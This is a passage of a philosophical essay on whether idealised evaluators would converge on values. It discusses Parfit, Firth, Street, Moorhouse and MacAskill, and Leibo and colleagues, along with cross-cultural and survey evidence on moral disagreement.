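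Hopster is also sceptical of Caligula, but for a different reason. An ideally coherent Caligula would have to take into account that people will hate and punish him, and imagine all the other things he could do for fun. The historical Caligula, who had a reputation for killing on a whim, probably did nothing of the kind, so he may well have been mistaken by his own standards. Hopster thinks that anyone who shared our evolutionary history, social practices and knowledge would be unlikely to go on wanting to torture people after so much reflection. Street herself says that an eccentric, if we imagined one accurately, would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". Hopster infers that our intuitions about such a creature may not be worth much.

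This helps a theorist who, like Broad, asks only about human beings. Humans share many needs, and Hopster expects their values to overlap a good deal. Nearly everyone takes a fire as a reason to keep their hand away, and nobody takes the colour purple as a reason to scream. But in 1994 Smith needed agreement among all possible rational beings, including any from other planets. Hopster admits that coherent eccentrics are possible in theory, but suggests that we shouldn't regard them as moral agents. Lenman's point about the daleks applies here. If Caligula's only fault is his values, excluding him produces agreement simply by removing someone who disagrees.

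Harman's counterexample to Smith is a successful criminal who sees no reason not to steal from or injure people outside his organisation. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* describes him as someone who has considered all the arguments and evidence, reasons without error, and does not suffer from weakness of will, but doesn't care about outsiders.

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith accused the criminal of intellectual arrogance, because almost everyone disagrees with him about what people have reason to do and he can't explain why his opinion should count for more than theirs. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate. It seems a criminal could be modest. He could admit that his critics are as clever as he is, listen to them patiently, and check his reasoning whenever they object. If he still didn't care about strangers, he could be called arrogant only for not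 adopting the majority's concerns. But by that standard, a lone opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society would have been arrogant too.

Harman's criminal can't be dismissed as an alien, since there are real gangsters. But no real gangster has ever been in ideal conditions, and one who imagined his victims' suffering as vividly as Firth required might start to care about them. Harman can stipulate that his criminal would not, which is enough to trouble Smith but not someone who predicts only that actual humans would agree.

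### Pain on Tuesdays

A defender of convergence could say that rationality requires more than being informed and coherent, and that the extra requirement would rule out the eccentrics. An example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* seems to support this. Parfit describes a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows exactly what the agony will be like, and his preferences don't contradict each other, but Parfit thought him plainly irrational.

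Street defends a version of this man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses her defence and distinguishes several versions of the story. The man's preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he scheduled on Monday. His earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, almost as though another person took over his body once a week. Street prefers to imagine a man called Indy, whose attitude doesn't change on Tuesdays. When the pain comes, he is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Indy doesn't seem so irrational, because it isn't clear that he is suffering.

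But if Indy isn't suffering, he may not be indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays either. Perhaps he is built so that pain doesn't make him suffer on that day. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* proposes a test. Indy has to choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, caused by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

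The test seems to defeat Street's defence of Indy, but it doesn't explain why a person who disregards agony on Tuesdays is irrational. Parfit, as a realist, could say that agony is equally bad on every day of the week. An ideal-response theorist can't build this into the ideal conditions without presupposing a value. The theorist might forbid arbitrary distinctions instead, but that may also make Hubin's man irrational for liking strawberries and disliking blackberries. And the rule would probably not exclude Caligula, who treats his own pain differently from other people's, because hardly anyone thinks that distinction is as arbitrary as the one between Tuesday and Wednesday.

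### One person, several idealised selves

Hubin thought that one person could make her desires coherent in more than one way. The order in which she has new experiences could also affect which desires she ends up with. Suppose Ann has never drunk wine and is going to taste two, one superb and one ordinary. If she tastes the superb one first, she may find every ordinary wine thin for the rest of her life. If she tastes the ordinary one first, she may come to love it, and still love it after tasting the superb one.

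Let S be Ann's psychology at the start, and let *f* and *g* be the changes that two experiences make to it. Her final desires are independent of the order of the experiences only if *f*(*g*(S)) is the same as *g*(*f*(S)), and nothing guarantees this. Ten experiences can occur in 3,628,800 different orders. These might all lead to the same result, but if they don't, "what Ann would want if she were fully informed" fits more than one set of desires, just as "the number whose square is four" fits both 2 and −2.

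David Velleman raised a related problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Brandt had defined rational desires as those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman objected that there are many ways to represent the same facts, and that a person's reaction may depend on which representation she sees. Someone deciding whether to eat chicken could study a table of figures about slaughterhouses or watch a film shot inside one. Both could be accurate, but the film might put her off when the table would not. The theorist could require her to see every accurate representation, but she would have to see them in some order, and the order might also affect her reaction.

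Whole lives are harder to compare than dinners. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that people can learn some of what a life is like only by living it. An idealised Ann would therefore need experience of all the lives open to her. She might live them one after another and remember each. But then she would know about other ways of life, so she could never learn what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community without that knowledge. Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. She would then remember judging each life by the standards she had at the time, and those judgements might conflict. Sobel saw no reason to expect her to have a single standpoint from which to resolve any conflict.

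Connie Rosati made a similar objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To appreciate a life fully, a person may need the character suited to it. A nun's devotion helps her see what is good about convent life, and a sceptic's irreverence helps her enjoy a life of argument. Nobody can be wholly devout and wholly irreverent at once, so Ann must have one character or another when she makes her final comparison, and the requirement that she be fully informed does not determine which.

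Several idealised Anns would be a problem, as Hubin saw, even for a theorist who only wants to say what is good for Ann. One of them might recommend the convent and another the debating hall. The theorist could say that something is good for Ann only if all of them would favour it. That would settle a good deal, since presumably none of them would choose a life of constant torture, but it might leave open the choice Ann wants help with, between the convent and the debating hall. Parfit's imprecise comparisons don't quite fit this case, because his idealised evaluators refuse to rank the careers of cellist and chemist, whereas the idealised Anns have definite rankings that contradict one another.

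Another possibility is to let the actual Ann decide how she wants to reflect, but she may choose badly out of ignorance. We could instead ask how she would want to reflect if she were better informed, but that raises the question of order again.

A realist has less to worry about. If there is an independent truth about which life is best for Ann, then at least one of her disagreeing idealised selves is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. On an ideal-response theory, there is no independent truth for reflection to miss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it odd to call such reflection an inquiry, since it could "veer in any old direction", such as towards maximising the number of bricks, and make that direction right just by continuing.

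Ann's values may also conflict before she idealises. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* presents this as a problem for theories like Street's. Suppose Ann judges that she has reason to stay and look after her father, and also that she has reason to take a job abroad, and each judgement counts against the other. If neither withstands scrutiny, Street seems committed to saying that Ann has no reason to do either, which is hard to believe.

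People's values also change over time. Hopster considers a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism. If something in his earlier outlook already counted against it, he can say that he was mistaken then. If nothing did, then on Street's theory his earlier judgements were correct *for him*, and Hopster thinks the man would be confused to criticise himself for them. That would be hard for him to accept, since he presumably thinks he was wrong whether or not he could have reasoned his way out of his racism.

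### What Firth's description leaves open

Because Firth's ideal observer is not an improved version of Ann or of anyone else, his definition avoids the question of which idealised Ann to consult. But everyone who fits the definition has to react alike.

Carson's 1984 book, *The Status of Morality*, allowed that they might not. Taliaferro disputed this in *Relativizing the Ideal Observer Theory* (1988), and Carson answered him a year later in *Could Ideal Observers Disagree?*

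Carson's argument can start from the last item on Firth's list, that the observer is otherwise a normal human being. Normal human beings vary a lot, for instance in how forgiving they are. Suppose a man committed a robbery thirty years ago and has lived blamelessly ever since. A stern observer might want him to go to prison, while a forgiving one might not. Neither knows the man or is angry with him. Both can imagine exactly what the robbery did to the victim and what prison would do to the robber, and each would react consistently to similar cases. Firth's list therefore gives no ground for disqualifying either observer.

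In Taliaferro's defence, omnipercipience might change a person more than we expect. Perhaps people are stern because they picture the victim more clearly than the robber, and forgiving because they picture the robber more clearly. An observer who pictured both perfectly might be neither. This is a plausible account of some disputes, but an observer who has felt both the victim's loss and the robber's fear still has to weigh them against each other, and against whatever importance she attaches to people getting what they deserve. It is not obvious that she could learn how to weigh them by feeling them more vividly.

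To defend Firth, Taliaferro also needs a positive reason to think that disagreement is impossible, not just a lack of reasons to expect it. Firth's definition requires unanimity, which a single stern observer among a million forgiving ones would break.

The theorist could supply one by adding to the list. Campbell's observer, who is benevolent and has the simplest psychology his other traits allow, would be unlikely to have a stern streak. But anyone who thinks robbers deserve punishment will ask why the observer should be benevolent instead of just. If the answer is that benevolence is morally better, the definition is circular. If the theorist simply chooses benevolence, a critic can choose justice, and they will have different observers and different verdicts.

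### How much present agreement proves

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue that humanity is further from converging on values than it can appear. Convergence can appear close because people around the world already agree that health, wealth and freedom are worth having, and many of their moral disagreements are really about facts. The essay is about whether people in the distant future are likely to bring about anything close to the best possible world.

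One objection is that people value health and wealth largely as means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. Once they have cured every disease and ended poverty, they may agree about very little else. The first might want to turn people into beings who feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the second could consider a disaster.

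People also have practical reasons to conform. Anyone with very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Outward conformity then tends to turn into belief. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the United States government put the church under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation that Mormons should give up the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement reached in this way is weak evidence of what people would think after free reflection.

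Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people's moral views may be close now only because people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres the two must still be close together, but this gives no reason to think that they will be close after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by only five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres and almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

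Walkers heading for the same town get closer as they go, so the image doesn't show that people will drift apart. Parfit thought that good arguments would draw people together in much this way. But the image does undermine any inference from agreement now to agreement later, so a defender of convergence needs some evidence that idealisation would lead people to the same values.

Past moral change is weak evidence that idealised evaluators would agree. Many societies have moved towards democracy, equality for women and the abolition of slavery, which could be a sign that people are gradually finding out what is right. But Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations. Liberal values might have spread because of which countries industrialised first and which won the Second World War. They might suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade when economies change. Or countries might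 benefit in global trade from resembling one another. People who grew up with modern values will also naturally see the changes that led to them as progress, whatever values came before. Moral argument may still have played a part in these changes.

Advanced AI might let people reflect far more and might correct many of their factual and logical mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill still expect people who start with different intuitions, or who prefer different ways of reflecting, to reach different conclusions. Some people might also refuse to defer to a more reflective version of themselves that they found alien.

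They argue against convergence mainly by considering what would follow if moral realism were true and if it were false. If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct morality may be so strange and demanding that they aren't moved by it, or would rather not find out about it. This doesn't contradict Parfit's prediction, which was only that people would agree in their beliefs.

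Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if realism is false, even shared beliefs are unlikely, because ethics has too many free parameters, meaning questions that facts and logic leave open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what sorts of brain produce it most efficiently. People who value several things also have to agree on how much of one to trade for another. The idealising procedure has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simple theories, how to resolve conflicts between one's own preferences, and how far one is willing to move from one's present views.

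A theorist could remove the procedural parameters by declaring one procedure correct for everybody. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this fits poorly with people's reasons for rejecting realism. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths will probably also doubt that there is an objectively correct way to idealise, and may ask why she should follow the declared procedure instead of the one she prefers.

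The argument makes complete agreement look very unlikely. But Moorhouse and MacAskill need almost complete agreement, because they think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and that small differences in values could therefore mean losing much of it. Parfit asked only for sufficiently similar beliefs, and two utilitarians who can't agree about which experience is the best may still easily agree that being burned alive is one of the worst.

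This also affects what Moorhouse and MacAskill say about a popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens. They think this is less likely than either convergence across many kinds of beings or hardly any convergence. In their view, shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead everyone to exactly the same values, and anything that could, such as an overwhelmingly good argument, would probably work on aliens too. This seems right about exact agreement. But shared biology might well produce rough agreement among humans, and that may be enough for an ideal-response theorist who accepts some gaps.

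### Convergence as an optional axiom

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss how AI systems should behave among people with different values. They think that much work on the subject rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. They call the axiom optional and doubtful, and propose dropping it and exploring what a theory looks like without it.

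Leibo and colleagues compare convergence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which implies that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. Geometers can replace the postulate with one that allows no parallels, or many, and still get a consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues suspect that convergence is similarly independent of the rest of ethics and AI safety. Mathematicians proved the postulate's independence by constructing models in which it fails and Euclid's other axioms hold. Leibo and colleagues offer no comparable proof, but the idea is easy to accept for ideal-response theories, since one can state the schema without assuming that the evaluators would all favour the same things.

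Still, whether people would agree under ideal conditions depends on what people are like, so choosing axioms can't settle it. Leibo and colleagues themselves say that people should study the question empirically instead of assuming an answer. Their more practical reason for dropping the axiom is that societies have to manage disagreement now, whether or not people would eventually agree.

They extend their doubts to factual questions, because they think the norms for weighing evidence and justifying beliefs are as culturally contingent as any others. An ideal-response theorist should hesitate to accept this. If there is no common standard for being well informed, there may be no common ideal conditions either, and groups could disagree about whose responses count before they considered values. It would also be hard to explain how the villagers who burn witches are mistaken, because the explanation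 requires that the absence of witches be a fact for them as well as for everyone else.

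## Evidence from cultures, experiments and philosophers

People disagree about many moral questions, but a disagreement is radical only if it would survive better information, impartiality and careful reflection, and nobody has observed people under those conditions. Researchers therefore either study ordinary people and argue that ignorance, bias and similar factors can't explain their disagreements, or study people who have already reflected a lot, such as moral philosophers.

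They also need to know which influences on a judgement count as faults. Many philosophers think emotions distort moral judgement, but they may also help people notice what matters. Because philosophers have not settled questions like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) warns that confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical may be premature.

### Hopi attitudes to animals

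Brandt, who helped develop ideal-response theories, wanted to know whether two groups could agree about the facts and still judge differently. Anthropologists did not always record enough detail to answer this, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, published as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich 2012) describes his best-known example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected to this.

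Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain why the Hopi tolerated treatment of animals that would disturb many outsiders, but found none. His informants did not think that animals cannot feel pain, or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. If anything, they thought of animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference of attitude, though he warned that ethnography is too uncertain to be very confident of this.

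Michele Moody-Adams criticised Brandt's conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). People in two societies may attach different meanings to the same act, so an outsider has to interpret the act before he can be sure that both sides are judging the same thing. She also objected to treating a culture as though it had a single moral outlook, since members of any society argue with one another. This is a good reason not to rely on one informant. But arguments among the Hopi would not help a defender of convergence, because two people can disagree radically even if they share a culture.

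Brandt's interviews also could not test the effects of the vivid imagination that Firth required. Brandt ruled out some false beliefs, but he could not find out what his informants would have thought of the game if they had imagined the bird's pain as clearly as their own.

### Honour and insults in the American South

The most widely discussed evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied violence among white Americans in *Culture of Honor* (1996). Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions of Britain. Thieves can easily drive animals away, and herders often lived far from any police, so a man needed a reputation for retaliating. Nisbett and Cohen argue that the resulting code of honour persisted after herding declined. White men in the South are much more likely than those elsewhere to be involved in killings that start with an argument,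 but no more likely to be involved in killings during a robbery or other serious crime. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" after various insults, and to think that a man who failed to respond violently was "not much of a man".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote to hundreds of employers across the United States, posing as a hardworking 27-year-old job applicant. In some letters the applicant admitted to having killed a man in a fight, after the man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In others he admitted to having stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies the researchers assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the applicant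 who had killed someone, but the two regions did not differ in their sympathy for the car thief. One southern employer told the applicant who had killed someone that anyone could probably have been in his situation, and invited him to drop in.

The other experiment used white male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan, who gave saliva samples before and after walking down a narrow corridor. The researchers' accomplice bumped into some of them there and called them an "asshole". The stress hormone cortisol rose by roughly 80% in the insulted southerners, about twice as much as in southerners who weren't insulted. Insulted northerners showed no such extra rise. Testosterone rose by more than 10% in the insulted southerners and by about 5% in the northerners.

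The saliva samples are weak evidence of a moral disagreement, since a man can be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to throw a punch. The letters are more relevant because the employers were judging a quarrel between strangers and had nothing obvious to gain from excusing the applicant. In that respect they were a little like Firth's disinterested observer.

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that the honour case is a plausible example of radical disagreement. Doris and Plakias gave the best-known version in 2008, and Doris and Stich make much the same argument. They consider the usual explanations of moral disagreement and find that none of them fits:

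- Self-interest does not seem to explain the difference, because southerners don't obviously profit from being quick to fight. They would also presumably apply the same standard to anyone in the applicant's position.
- Factual ignorance does not seem to explain it either. Both groups would presumably accept the applicant's account of what happened in the bar, and both know that "asshole" is an insult.
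- Nobody has found any defect of reasoning in southerners apart from the attitudes in dispute, and it would beg the question to count those attitudes as the defect.

Southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence their code causes. But they might also decide that honour is worth the violence, and Doris and Stich think anyone who predicts a change of mind has to give evidence for it. They find the case especially troubling for defenders of convergence because northerners and southerners already share so much. If even these two groups would not agree, there is little reason to expect agreement between Parisians and the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon.

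Doris and Stich argue by elimination, so their argument depends on having considered every alternative, and they admit that they have not. One possibility is that the two groups apply the same principle in different circumstances. If a man's neighbours take advantage of anyone who ignores an insult, he may be right that he has to retaliate to protect himself, and a northerner who moved there might come to agree. The police have replaced the herders' private justice, but a reputation for toughness can remain useful as long as other people care about it. This would not explain everything, though, because someone who calls a peaceful man "not much of a man" seems to be criticising his character rather than his prudence.

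Fraser and Hauser, in *The Argument from Disagreement and the Role of Cross-Cultural Empirical Data*, raise a different doubt, that northerners and southerners may have no real moral disagreement because both disapprove of violence after an insult and northerners just disapprove more strongly. That conclusion seems unwarranted, at least for an ideal-response theorist. Two judges who disapprove of a killing to different degrees may disagree about whether the killer should spend two years in prison or twenty, and the theorist wants to know which sentence idealised evaluators would favour.

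Doris and Plakias also used unpublished data about a well-known thought experiment, which Fitzpatrick describes in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014). Someone commits a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities don't know who did it, but unless they punish someone at once, a riot will kill many people. They frame an innocent man. American students of European descent tended to think this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to think it was right, and to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups' answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer, did not differ significantly. Because the case is imaginary, neither group had a personal stake in it.

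Fitzpatrick points out that the two groups may share their basic values. Both seem to care about the innocent man's liberty and about peace in the town, but to disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. A realist may find this less worrying than a dispute over whether liberty matters at all, though *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects a defence of realism that relies on shared values. Shared values would do little to help someone who defines right acts by how idealised evaluators would respond. If half of those evaluators would favour framing the man and half would not, they disagree about the act even if they share basic values.

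### Omissions and accidents

Fraser and Hauser think better evidence comes from a 2010 study by Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser of a rural Mayan community in Chiapas, Mexico. Participants considered imaginary cases in which somebody causes harm or merely allows it. For example, one man might push a stranger into the path of a truck, while another sees the truck coming and doesn't shout a warning. Western internet users judge harmful actions substantially worse than omissions with the same result, and so did Mayans living in a nearby town, but the rural Mayans did not. Like Westerners, however, the rural Mayans thought it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect.

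This looks more like a disagreement of principle than the honour case does, because the rural participants gave no moral weight to the distinction between acts and omissions, which many Western moralists consider basic. But the town Mayans were also more educated, so schooling may explain the difference. Even if it does, it isn't obvious which group would change its mind after further reflection. Utilitarian philosophers have thought about the distinction at great length, and they agree with the rural participants.

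H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared how people in ten societies judged accidental and deliberate wrongs. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. In both Western groups, people judged an act much more harshly if it was deliberate. In some of the other societies, intention made little difference, and in some cases none.

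Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* criticises the method of this study. Work in Madagascar suggests one way such results could mislead. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) found that Malagasy people seem to ignore intention when they talk about incest. They expect catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and they hold the whole community responsible for putting things right. But the same people readily distinguish accidents from deliberate acts when they discuss other wrongs, and they understand the distinction in cases of incest too. Astuti and Bloch argue that the Malagasy people are thinking both about who is to blame and about what incest would do to society.

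A participant who seems to think accidents are as bad as deliberate wrongs may therefore be answering a question about damage when the researcher meant to ask about blame. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge some acts only by what they can observe. The real difference between societies may then be how often people do this, and people in different conditions could have good reasons to do it more or less often.

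### Intuition and reflection

Fitzpatrick raises an objection to all of these studies, based on a theory of moral psychology that Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada. According to Sripada and Stich, children automatically absorb the norms of the people around them, often without anyone stating them. When they later see someone break one of these norms, they feel anger or disgust and immediately judge the act wrong. They have no direct access to the norm that produced the judgement, so they may be unable to explain it. This fits what psychologists call moral dumbfounding. For example, many people condemn consensual sex between siblings and go on condemning it after failing to give any reason that survives questioning.

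People can also reason about morality slowly and deliberately, and sometimes they change their minds. But Fitzpatrick thinks that people seldom reason this way, and that the participants in these studies were probably reporting quick intuitions, which are only the starting point for reflective equilibrium. Comparing northerners' and southerners' intuitions may therefore be like comparing two students' first guesses at a sum to see whether they would agree after working it out.

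Stich is confident that people who start with different norms would also finish with different norms, because he thinks reflection mainly tidies up what they started with. Fitzpatrick replies that reflection may change people more than Stich allows. Someone aiming for a fully coherent outlook has to remove contradictions, find principles that explain her judgements, connect them with what she knows about human beings, and perhaps seek out experiences and people that might change her mind. She may end up keeping few of the norms she grew up with.

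Fitzpatrick thinks nobody can currently tell whether northerners and southerners would agree, partly because supporters of reflective equilibrium have described it so vaguely. For example, they have not made clear whether someone whose moral beliefs conflict with her other beliefs must always give up the moral ones, or how she should choose between equally coherent ways of resolving the conflict. Doris and Plakias's "confident speculation" against convergence therefore seems too confident, as would any prediction that reflection will produce convergence.

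The same objection weakens the evidence of moral agreement. If people hold most of their moral views without having reflected on them, the views they share may come from a common upbringing or an inborn tendency, and Smith cannot assume that argument produced past agreement. Fitzpatrick mentions research by John Mikhail, who found striking similarities across cultures in norms about physical assault. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, goes further and claims that there is little moral disagreement in the world. But Sauer uses this against realism, and argues that we would expect a lot of disagreement if moral truths were independent of our minds.

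### Disputes among philosophers

Moral philosophers have done some reflecting, have time to find out the facts, know one another's arguments, and have colleagues who are quick to point out their mistakes. Brian Leiter argues that their disputes are therefore much better evidence than the customs of distant peoples, an argument he finds in Friedrich Nietzsche's work (*Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement in Nietzsche*, 2009). After more than two thousand years, philosophers have not reached a rational consensus on any substantive, foundational claim about morality. They disagree about whether an act is right because of its results or because of the principle behind it, and about whether moral theory should start with right action at all. In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), written for the National Humanities Center, Leiter adds that lifelong Kantians never seem to become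 utilitarians, or vice versa.

Leiter proposes that moral philosophers keep disagreeing because there are no objective moral facts. On his account, they can still build valid arguments for opposing theories because each theory's premises meet the psychological needs of some philosophers, who then accept them as true. Parfit would say that secular ethics is still young. Leiter replies that Kantians and utilitarians have been refining their theories for over two hundred years without getting any closer to agreement on fundamentals.

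The latest PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, supports Leiter's description of the theoretical disputes. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, about 23% of those they invited. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer:

| Question | Philosophers' answers |
|---|---|
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
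| Should one divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is it ordinarily permissible to eat animals? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Is abortion in the first three months ordinarily permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |

(Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character is like.)

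Philosophers divide almost evenly over moral theories, but they agree much more about abortion. An ideal-response theorist needs evaluators to favour the same things, but not for the same reasons. A consequentialist and a deontologist who both think abortion is permissible have the same response to it. They respond differently when their theories recommend different acts, as in the footbridge case.

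Mark Boespflug (2025) investigated practical questions in more detail in two surveys, reported in *The Scope of Moral Disagreement and the Conciliationist Case for Moral Skepticism*. For the first, he recruited 364 people with a graduate degree in philosophy, mainly through two popular philosophy websites. Most of them worked on ethics. For the second, he invited 136 ethicists from a random sample of American universities and colleges, and 48 took part. Among participants in the first survey who gave an opinion, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. Among those specialising in punishment, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. In the second survey, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone condemned slavery. Even splits were unusual across the roughly one hundred issues, although participants did split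 almost evenly over normative theory, the justification of punishment, and abortion in the last three months of pregnancy.

How much agreement the surveys find also depends on how specific the question is. Bourget and Chalmers asked about eating animals "in ordinary circumstances" and found philosophers divided. Boespflug asked separately about meat from factory farms and humanely raised meat. Most participants with an opinion thought it wrong to eat meat from factory farms, but the results for humanely raised meat were very different. Some philosophers who give opposite answers to the general question may be thinking of different kinds of farms.

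Agreement among ethicists could also reflect shared politics. Liberals outnumbered conservatives about ten to one in Boespflug's surveys. Boespflug replies that conservative ethicists often take positions people associate with liberals. In the first survey, 80% of conservatives wanted background checks for all gun sales. But only 10% described themselves as pro-choice, so the liberal majority on abortion may depend a good deal on who becomes a philosopher. The second survey can't settle this, because a group of 48 with that political balance would include only a handful of conservatives.

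Boespflug was arguing against philosophers who think disagreement prevents anyone from having moral knowledge. For that purpose, it matters whether 5% or 50% of experts dissent. It matters less for Firth's definition, which requires unanimity. But a small dissenting minority of actual ethicists need not include any ideal observers, because the dissenters may have made a mistake, and the majority may have made one too.

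### Whether training makes better judges

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it, but they did not agree about what it consists in.

Experiments on how people respond to wording give some reason for doubt. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people preferred to save 200 for certain. But when the researchers described the certain outcome as 400 deaths, most chose the gamble, although the outcomes were the same.

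Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on a version of this problem in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They also varied the order in which participants saw trolley cases. The wording and the order influenced the philosophers at least as much as they influenced other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less influenced, and neither were those who had to wait and were encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case.

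These results are awkward for Leiter as well as for anyone who relies on philosophers' agreement. If philosophers are as prone to such errors as other people, some of their disputes may come from faults that idealisation would remove. But the order of two examples is unlikely to explain why one philosopher is a lifelong Kantian and another a lifelong utilitarian. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested reactions to a few puzzles, not theories that people had defended for decades.

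Upbringing and social class could have a more lasting influence. Doris and Stich describe a study in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts that were offensive but harmless. In one story, a man buys a dead chicken, has sex with it, cooks it and eats it. Participants of lower socioeconomic status were more inclined to think that somebody should stop or punish him. Doris and Stich have the impression that philosophical audiences usually take the more tolerant view, but these audiences are overwhelmingly of higher status. So even if philosophers all agreed about this case, they might agree because few of them grew up poor.

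Leiter has conceded that philosophers cannot find the best explanation of their own disputes by reflection alone. In his replies to critics for the National Humanities Center (2010), he agrees with Peter Kail that he needs to give more psychological detail, though he thinks existing research on moral judgement fits Nietzsche's account. He also needs this detail to answer an objection. As a critic pointed out to Leiter (2009), philosophers disagree about whether tables exist and about the nature of space and time, yet few people conclude that there are no facts about such things. Leiter's argument depends on the best explanation of a disagreement, not on how long it has lasted, so he has to show that psychological needs explain philosophers' moral theories better than they explain their theories about tables.

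Nobody has yet followed people who disagree through a long period of reflection. All of these studies compare people's views as they are, whether of Hopi parents, southern employers or professors of ethics. Researchers could instead ask northerners and southerners to spend a year learning the same facts, meeting victims of violence and men who had lost their reputations, and answering one another's arguments. If their views about insults came closer together, the researchers would still have to find out whether the arguments had persuaded them or they had just grown tired of disagreeing with people they now knew.

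## What disagreement does to a theory based on ideal responses

An ideal-response theorist can't assume that idealised evaluators would agree. If they wouldn't, perhaps nothing is valuable, or only the things they would all favour are. Contested claims might instead be neither true nor false, or true for some people and false for others. Relativists hold the last of these views, but disagreement alone doesn't establish it.

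### All, most, some or one

Ideal-response theories share a schema that doesn't specify how many evaluators must respond favourably. This omission makes no difference as long as the evaluators all agree.

Suppose there are only three evaluators, Ann, Ben and Cara, and that they would still disagree under ideal conditions. All three would favour relieving a stranger's pain. Ann and Ben would favour letting off the robber who has lived blamelessly for thirty years. Only Cara would favour fighting a man who has insulted you. What is valuable then depends on how many of them have to favour it:

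| Item | Who would favour it | If all must favour it | If most must | If at least one must | If the speaker's own idealised self must |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving a stranger's pain | Ann, Ben, Cara | Valuable | Valuable | Valuable | Valuable, whoever is speaking |
| Letting the robber off | Ann, Ben | Not valuable | Valuable | Valuable | Valuable only if Ann or Ben is speaking |
| Fighting over an insult | Cara | Not valuable | Not valuable | Valuable | Valuable only if Cara is speaking |

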